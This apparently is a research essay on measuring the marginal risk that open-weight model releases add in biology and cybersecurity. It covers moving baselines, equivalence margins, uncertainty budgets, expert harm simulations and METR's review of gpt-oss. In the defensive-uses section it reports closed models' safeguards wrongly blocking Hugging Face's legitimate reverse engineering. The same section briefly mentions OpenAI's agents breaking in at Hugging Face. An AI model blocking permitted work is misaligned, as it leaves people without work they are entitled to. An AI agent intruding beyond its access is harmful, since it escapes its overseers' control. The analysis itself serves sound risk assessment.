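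A release's scores understate the biological risk it adds among novices if it makes fewer confident errors than existing open models, and overstate that risk if it makes more. It is unclear which is true of gpt-oss. SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3, but nobody has estimated how that difference would affect novices. Open models as a group will probably also become more reliable, which would raise the absolute risk even if no single release stood out.

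### Defensive uses

Software companies, security teams and researchers can also use an open model, and their work with it may reduce the harm attackers cause. In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that open-weight models carry distinct risks but argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers have.

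Their best evidence is what happened at Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. The company first tried advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but the models' safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. It then used open-weight models for the investigation. A closed model with equal or better scores was therefore no substitute when the company needed one. The argument would be weaker if developers of closed models gave verified defenders versions that did not refuse. This seems feasible for large companies, though slower for a small firm in the middle of an attack.

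Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than the people they attack. A hospital, for example, cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

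The disagreement is partly about how many organisations install the fixes for flaws that defenders find. Suppose a release leads attackers to make 50% more attempts, while defenders use the same model to find and fix 40% of the flaws that attackers would have used. If every organisation installs the fixes, successful attacks fall by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If only half do, successful attacks rise by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Large technology companies would probably benefit from the release in both cases, but the hospital in Papadatos's example might be worse off.

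A developer also has to measure the defensive benefit against the same baseline as the risk. If defenders already have an equally good open model, a new one adds little for them. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period. During it, defenders with access to the best closed models can fix problems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Releasing an open model as capable as the best closed ones would give defenders a new tool but end that period early.

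Defensive uses probably offset less of the risk in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine or treatment takes much longer to develop and distribute. Guerra's proposed defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and responding to and attributing attacks quickly. Models may help with some of these, but none depends mainly on publishing the weights of a more capable model.

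### A moving baseline

Marginal risk is measured against the world without the release, and that baseline changes while the developer is still assessing it. SecureBio's comparison was out of date before OpenAI released gpt-oss because it left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which attackers could already download. Leaving them out made the release look riskier than it was.

Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison with existing models "a moving target". They note that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Omitting such evaluations seems to be normal. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches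 the paper proposes, and most met none. A developer who wants an up-to-date baseline therefore usually has to test the rival models itself.

Models that appear after the release matter in another way, because they limit how long its effect lasts. If an equally capable open model would have come out anyway, then roughly:

marginal risk = added harm per month × months until the equal model would have appeared

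A release that adds $24 million of expected harm a year has a marginal risk of $8 million if a comparable model would have come out four months later, and $14 million if it would have come out seven months later. If no comparable model came out, the added harm would continue for as long as people used the release.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones give some idea of how long a capability takes to reach open models. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability.

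| Date of estimate | What it covers | Average lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months, or 7 index points |
| May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The change from three months to four is too small to show that the gap widened. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, covers about 11 index points. The larger figure for cybersecurity suggests that general ability is a poor proxy for cyber ability. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks and concludes that they understate it by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models may have inflated the gap on the private ones.

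An average lag can also be a poor estimate of the lag behind a particular model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. The open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out eight months later, in April 2026, and score 149.9 and 151.6.

The lag between open and closed models applies to a developer about to release the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones. A model only slightly ahead of other open models will usually lose its lead sooner. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. By the end of August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had both passed it on ExploitBench.

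In general ability, gpt-oss may have been no better than open models that were already public when it was released. Epoch AI scores it at 140.8, below two of those models, DeepSeek R1-0528 (142.2) and Qwen3 Thinking (145.8), although the uncertainty intervals overlap. These scores support the view that the release did not advance the overall frontier of open models, but they don't explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench, which measures a much narrower skill.

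The formula for the wait assumes that the release does not help developers build the later model. If other developers learn from the published weights or train on the model's outputs, their models arrive sooner, and part of the harm from those models counts toward the release's marginal risk. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### Closed models as part of the baseline

A closed model with safeguards is harder to place in the baseline than an open one because safeguards vary widely, as the range of refusal rates in SecureBio's test shows.

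Safeguards also reduce the number of attempts, which capability scores don't measure. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Someone running their own copy of an open model can't be detected and banned this way. Monitoring helps less in cybersecurity because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, looking for vulnerabilities is often legitimate work, and a company may not be able to tell which users are malicious.

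A closed model's contribution to the baseline can also shrink after the estimate is complete, because its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The open release stays available, so an open model that adds no risk beyond a poorly protected closed model today might add a good deal next year, even if its weights don't change.

### Small steps and large totals

The usual argument for assessing marginal risk is that a developer should be held responsible for the difference its own decision makes. Tse and colleagues write that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Withholding such a model would leave attackers with the models they already have and deprive legitimate users of whatever the new one does better.

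One objection to comparing each release with the best existing model is that small increases add up. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each 3 points better than the last on a test with a margin of error of 5 points. All ten can truthfully report that their model is within the margin of error of the best existing one. Attackers end up with a model 30 points better than the one they started with, though no developer has reported an increase. A comparison with a fixed starting point would have detected the change by the second release, which was 6 points ahead.

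Real steps have been larger than this. A developer whose model matched GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in September 2026 could correctly have claimed a marginal risk near zero on that test. But the best score among open-weight models had more than doubled since June, according to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3.

Estimates of marginal risk can miss harm when they assume that other developers will release similar models anyway. If two developers hold equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish, both can calculate that their own release adds almost nothing. Both then publish, and the resulting harm appears in neither estimate. Each calculation may be right for that developer alone, but it cannot justify a rule for all developers, since they could have avoided the harm by holding back together. This objection is stronger if such coordination is realistic. Coordination would be difficult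 with capable developers in several countries and no shared standard for release, but developers do sometimes hold back, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

The two kinds of risk also need different evidence. The gpt-oss tests are fairly good evidence that the model was not much better at biology than other open models, but much weaker evidence that models at this level are safe. The safety claim depends on o3 being below OpenAI's High threshold, which OpenAI judged using similar proxy tests. If those tests miss something that novices find useful, o3, gpt-oss and the open comparison models could all have been above the threshold, and the comparison between them would have looked the same. Wallace and colleagues based their judgement on both the model's absolute capability and its position relative to other open models, but their warning about a series of releases applies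 to any developer who relies on the relative evidence alone.

Supporters of open release reasonably reply that benefits also add up over a series of releases, and that small steps give defenders time to adapt that one large jump would not. A limit on absolute risk that ignores what is already public could also block every new open model, including ones safer than the older models that would stay in use. Even a substantial marginal risk would not by itself settle whether to release a model, because withholding it has drawbacks too.

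Tse and colleagues accept the comparison with existing models but want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the capability level at which open release is acceptable. In their framework, that level also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model might be acceptable with thorough DNA screening but not without it. This seems the better position, because a developer can find that its model's marginal risk is close to zero even though the absolute risk from models of that kind is already too high. Withholding one more model would then achieve little, and the most useful measures would also work against models people have already downloaded, such as DNA screening and faster installation of security fixes.

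## How a developer can state the uncertainty

After testing, a developer must decide whether to release the weights, using a measured lead that there are several reasons to doubt. Reporting only "no significant difference" from existing models is not enough if the test was small, because, as shown earlier, that result is weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

Suppose a new model leads the strongest existing open-weight model by 4 points on 50 paired questions. The standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from −10 to 18. The lead is not significant, but the interval is too wide to show that it is small. A developer can get a nonsignificant result for most pairs of models by keeping the test short, while a longer test is more likely to find a significant difference that the developer then has to explain.

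### The equivalence margin

If an equivalence margin is agreed in advance, the developer can claim that the release adds no important risk only if the whole interval lies below the margin. A short test then no longer helps the developer, because it tends to produce a wide interval. Similarly, the manufacturer of a generic medicine has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original, within limits the regulator set beforehand.

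Only the upper end of the interval matters for marginal risk, because attackers can keep using the existing model if the new one is less useful to them.

| Measured lead | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Below a margin of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | −10 to 18 | No | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 to 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 1 | 10 to 14 | Yes | No |

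Showing that a lead is below the margin takes about as many questions as detecting a gap of that size. If the true lead is zero and the margin is 10 points, the test needs about 190 paired questions. If the new model truly leads by 4 points, it needs about 520, because the true lead is only 6 points below the margin.

### Choosing and fixing the margin

The margin is the largest increase in capability that counts as negligible, which depends on the harm the increase would do, so a developer cannot derive it from statistics alone. In the earlier invented example, if harm rises steadily with test score, each point adds $2 million of harm a year. A developer willing to tolerate $20 million of added harm a year could then set a margin of 10 points.

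If experts instead expect a jump in harm somewhere between 50% and 70%, each point inside that range adds an average of $10 million a year in harm, and the margin falls to 2 points. A 4-point lead would then be twice the margin, though it would be negligible if harm rises steadily, so the developer has to state whether it assumed a steady rise or a jump.

The developer also has to set the margin before it sees any results, because a developer that already knows the interval ends at 8.9 can easily find reasons to choose a margin of 10.

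*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. In one invented example, a developer registers beforehand that a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, and calls for more testing. These cut-offs concern absolute capability, but a developer can state an equivalence margin for the difference between models in the same way.

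Fixing the margin helps little if the developer can still change the scoring. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same threat-intelligence benchmark, which includes writing rules to detect attacks. On one part, the median open-weight model led the median closed model 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's own scoring. Under the paper's alternative scoring, the closed models led 0.70 to 0.63.

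The developer should decide in advance on the tests and their weights, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals. It should also list the comparison models and set a date after which it will add no more. If a much stronger open model appears after that date, the developer can report the planned comparison and the new one side by side.

### An uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists each known source of error, its size and its effect on the result. Calibration laboratories routinely use such budgets. For an open-weight release, the budget should also separate random errors from systematic ones.

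In a hypothetical release, the developer sets a margin of 10 points, then runs four cybersecurity tests of 96 tasks each. The new model scores an average of 4 points higher than the strongest existing open-weight model.

| Source of error | Kind | Size | Running range for the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck of the attempts | Random | Standard error of 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| Variation between tests | Random, if the tests are a fair sample | Standard error of 2 | −2.3 to 10.3 |
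| Unequal elicitation | Systematic | −6 to +8 | −8.3 to 18.3 |

If a developer counts only sampling error, the upper end of the 95% interval is 4 + 1.96 × 2.5, or 8.9 points. That is inside the margin, so the developer could report a negligible lead.

The next step allows for the choice of tests. If the true lead varies by about 4 points from one relevant test to another, the average over four tests has a further standard error of 2 points (4 ÷ √4). Independent random errors combine as squares:

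total standard error = √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2

The upper end rises to 10.3, just outside the margin.

For elicitation, the bias formula adds the new model's gap to the measured lead and subtracts the comparison model's gap. Suppose the developer judges that attackers could get 2 to 10 more points out of the new model than the developer did, and 2 to 8 more out of the comparison model. The correction is then between −6 (2 − 8) and +8 (10 − 2). Adding −6 to the low end of the lead's range and +8 to the high end gives a range of about −8 to 18.

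The developer adds this correction directly because its range is a judgment and has no sampling distribution. If the developer assumed that every correction between −6 and +8 is equally likely, it could combine the correction with the random errors and get a narrower interval of about −5 to 15. That assumption may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the combined interval can't tell how much of it came from data.

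Keeping the parts separate also helps the developer decide what to do next. Using ten times as many tasks in each test would lower the final upper end only from 18.3 to 16.2. Halving the elicitation range, perhaps by giving the comparison model the same fine-tuning, would lower it to 14.3. If the measured lead stayed at 4, tripling the number of tests and narrowing the elicitation range to between −2 and +2 would lower the upper end to 9.6, which is inside the margin.

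### Weak points in the budget

Small choices of method can change the conclusion. Many equivalence tests use a one-sided 95% limit, which has a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96. With both random errors included, the upper end would then be 9.3 instead of 10.3, and the release would pass at that stage. Either convention is defensible if the developer chose it beforehand.

The budget also treats the 4-point spread between tests as known from earlier comparisons. If the developer estimated the total error from only these four leads, the usual correction for small samples would replace 1.96 with 3.18. At the same standard error, the upper end would be 14.2 even before an allowance for elicitation.

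The elicitation range is the least certain entry, and it depends on the attacker. Z.ai's two months of further work on GLM-5.2 added about 30 points on ExploitBench. A range that stops at +8 can't cover an attacker with comparable resources, so the developer has to state which attackers it covers.

Some errors, such as contamination or a missing type of test, have no agreed size in points. The developer can still list them and say which way each one probably pushes the result.

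### From points to harm

At some stage, a developer has to convert a range expressed in test points into a judgement about harm. Murray and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, does this by having experts estimate how a language model of a given ability would change each factor in one attack scenario.

For each factor, the experts consider about five levels of ability. They give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They make these estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them, but they do not have to agree.

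A computer simulation then runs many thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every factor and calculating the total harm. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so that expert's consistent optimism or pessimism affects the total. A developer could use the resulting distribution of harm to say, for example, that it is 90% confident that expected damage exceeds a certain sum.

Murray and colleagues measure uplift from a world with little or no use of AI, which is the wrong baseline for an open-weight release. A developer would have to run the simulation once with the ability of the best existing models and once with the new model added, then subtract the first result from the second. Using the same expert's values in both runs removes errors that add the same amount to both totals, but an error in the damage per successful attack remains because it multiplies the difference.

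A release can add risk even when the best estimate of the new model's lead over the existing one is zero. Suppose the new model is equally likely to be 8 points better or 8 points worse. If it is worse, attackers ignore it and the release adds no harm. If it is better, the release adds $16 million of harm a year, at $2 million per point. The expected added harm is therefore $8 million a year.

The experts' uncertainty makes the range of harm much wider than the range of points. If they put the harm anywhere from $1 million to $4 million per point, a true lead of 18 points would add between $18 million and $72 million a year. The margin of 10 points assumed $2 million per point, so a cautious developer who used $4 million would have set it at 5.

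### A test with falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches incorrect probabilities. They took a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, changed three of them, and rewrote the reasoning to match. They then gave the scenario to one cybersecurity expert and warned him that it might contain false values, but didn't tell him which ones.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | The expert's response |
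|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected in the right direction all three times, which is encouraging. But "a little high" is a mild response to a false estimate 20 or 35 points above the original, and a reviewer who expects false values will look harder than usual. Murray and colleagues present his comments on the three false values but not on the nine genuine ones, so it is unclear whether he could tell false values from genuine ones or just objected often.

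The test also covered only the baseline without AI, where experts can draw on past incidents. Even there, Murray and colleagues warned that the source material for all three original estimates was weak. Experts have much less evidence when they judge how a new model would change an attack.

Experts with the right knowledge are scarce, so the team also tried language models as estimators, giving one model five expert profiles. The simulated experts' estimates closely tracked those of one of two human groups. They also changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the team swapped one cybersecurity benchmark for a similar one. This consistency is useful for checking a calculation, but all five simulated experts could share the same mistake.

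Murray and colleagues acknowledge limits of their simulation that are important for open weights. It captures uncertainty about averages, so it probably understates total risk when a rare event, such as a pandemic, could do far more damage than all the others. It also leaves out the link between attackers' chance of success and their number, although better odds would probably attract more attackers. They expect that the chance of under-elicitation would outweigh every other factor if the model included it. In the invented budget, elicitation adds 8 points to the upper end, compared with 6.3 for both random errors together.

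Murray and colleagues propose testing their forecasts by registering predictions before uplift studies and by watching data on real attacks. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware, where criminals both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it, once language models saturate a benchmark called BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. They advise anyone running such a check to track the best open models separately from the best closed ones, which would help isolate the effect of open releases.

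### What METR could and could not check

Few developers of open-weight models publish enough information to build an uncertainty budget. The RAND review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that most have not adapted their evaluations to open release at all.

OpenAI did more than most developers for gpt-oss, including having METR and others review its fine-tuning method before the release. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one only partly addressed.

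| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI did more to draw out gpt-oss's abilities than to widen the set of tests, probably in part because it had asked reviewers for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The review still made the scores more accurate, because it led OpenAI to correct an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and rerun every model on the corrected test.

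METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests then in use. Whether a model counted as High in biology might therefore depend heavily on this one test. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for the High level, and OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

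Secret thresholds may still help keep a company's own staff disciplined, but readers can't check whether the company kept to them, and allowing that check is the main reason to register thresholds in advance. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests updating the thresholds regularly and sharing each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it.

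METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the early draft and the published study that it had used in discussing these criteria. The review also excluded some plausible routes to harm. For example, the threat model did not cover a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker retraining gpt-oss for its own research and publishing the result.

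### Reporting standards and legal duties

STREAM is the most detailed reporting standard for these tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Several of them would supply entries for an uncertainty budget:

- the number of questions and of test runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
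- the automated grader's agreement with human graders
- the results that would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered them in advance
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

STREAM assesses only how tests are reported, so a developer could earn full marks with poor tests as long as readers can see that they are poor. It also calls for a human baseline or, where there is none, some other point of comparison, so a report that compares the model with human experts need not mention any existing open model. A developer could therefore satisfy all 28 criteria without providing any evidence about the marginal risk of releasing the weights.

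The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones to guide the release decision. Developers can release the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and suspend it in the red zone. A model qualifies as green only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as for the original. The framework relies on an overall judgement, so two developers with the same interval could place a model in different zones.

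The invented release would probably belong in the yellow zone, because its best estimate is below the margin but the upper end of the range is far above it. The developer could start with hosted access to learn how people use the model. They would learn much less about what people could do after fine-tuning their own copy, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

Tse and colleagues scale the required effort to how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. This could miss a release that trails the best closed models but is far ahead of every other open model, and such a release is likely to have a high marginal risk. Their proposal for retesting fits the budget better. Developers would repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, post-training, tools or form of release change materially, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

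Governments, at least in North America, require less detail than these documents recommend. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has recommended that the federal government standardise testing and auditing, and require audits where it has the authority. NIST's statistical methods are also guidance. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In Canada, ISED's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, data and procedure. In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them since August 2025 (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*).

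### Cost, false precision and hazardous details

The arithmetic in an uncertainty budget takes almost no work, since it mostly uses results the developer already has, but fine-tuning other developers' models and getting expert judgement are expensive. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. A small company can't do that much work for every release.

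Mougan and colleagues propose a three-step test of whether an evaluation is worth requiring. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the proposal, lists computing, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens to weigh. For an open-weight release, further work is worth doing when it could change the decision. A detailed scenario model will add little if the upper end of the estimate is far below the margin even after a generous allowance for elicitation, or if the lower end is already above the margin. The invented release lies between these cases, so more work could change the decision.

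The objection about false precision is harder to answer. The figure of 18.3 rests partly on a guess about elicitation, and people may quote it as if someone had measured it. But a developer who calls the risk "small" has made the same guess without showing it. Murray and colleagues also point out that a number is easier to check against events than a word such as "significantly", so forecasters learn more from their mistakes.

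Numbers are preferable if the developer rounds them sensibly and marks which ones are judgements. When experts disagree by a factor of ten or more, broad bands represent the uncertainty better than a single figure for harm. Murray and colleagues describe one such scheme, by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which each band covers roughly a factor of ten or more. In biology, the evidence may not support anything finer. The lack of recent attacks puts a rough upper bound on past risk but is little help in estimating how a better model would change the risk.

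Publishing details of an evaluation can also help attackers. A description of the training data that raised a model's score would help anyone trying to repeat the work. Even naming the test a new model leads could show attackers which model to download. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave out sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

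*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes tiers for how widely to share information about biology tests. Main findings, general methods and limitations can usually be public. Full threat models and detailed analysis go to trusted networks, while specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. The right tier can change with the results.

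Under this scheme, a developer could normally publish the interval, the margin, the direction of each bias and a list of what it did not test. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep fine-tuning data private, but a much weaker reason for OpenAI to have withheld its High thresholds from METR, which had already signed a nondisclosure agreement and received a detailed description of that data.

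### A model statement

Six sentences are enough to give readers the main points, with the budget and the scenario models in an appendix. For the invented release, the statement might read:

> On four cybersecurity tests chosen in advance, the new model scored an average of 4 points higher than the strongest open-weight model available on the cut-off date, with a 95% interval of −2.3 to 10.3 points for random error. Allowing for unequal elicitation, which requires some judgement, widens the range to about −8 to 18 points, so the developer cannot claim that the lead is within its 10-point margin. Fine-tuning only the new model probably exaggerated its lead, but attackers' later work on the weights could make the true lead larger than measured. The tests did not cover defended networks, attackers working alongside the model, or the effect of its low running cost on the number of attacks. Both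 models can already exploit known flaws in poorly maintained systems, so the absolute risk is substantial even if the true lead is zero. The developer will withhold the weights until it has fine-tuned the comparison model in the same way and run more kinds of test. It will then publish them only if the upper end of the range is below 10 points and the new model fails to complete an attack on a defended network.
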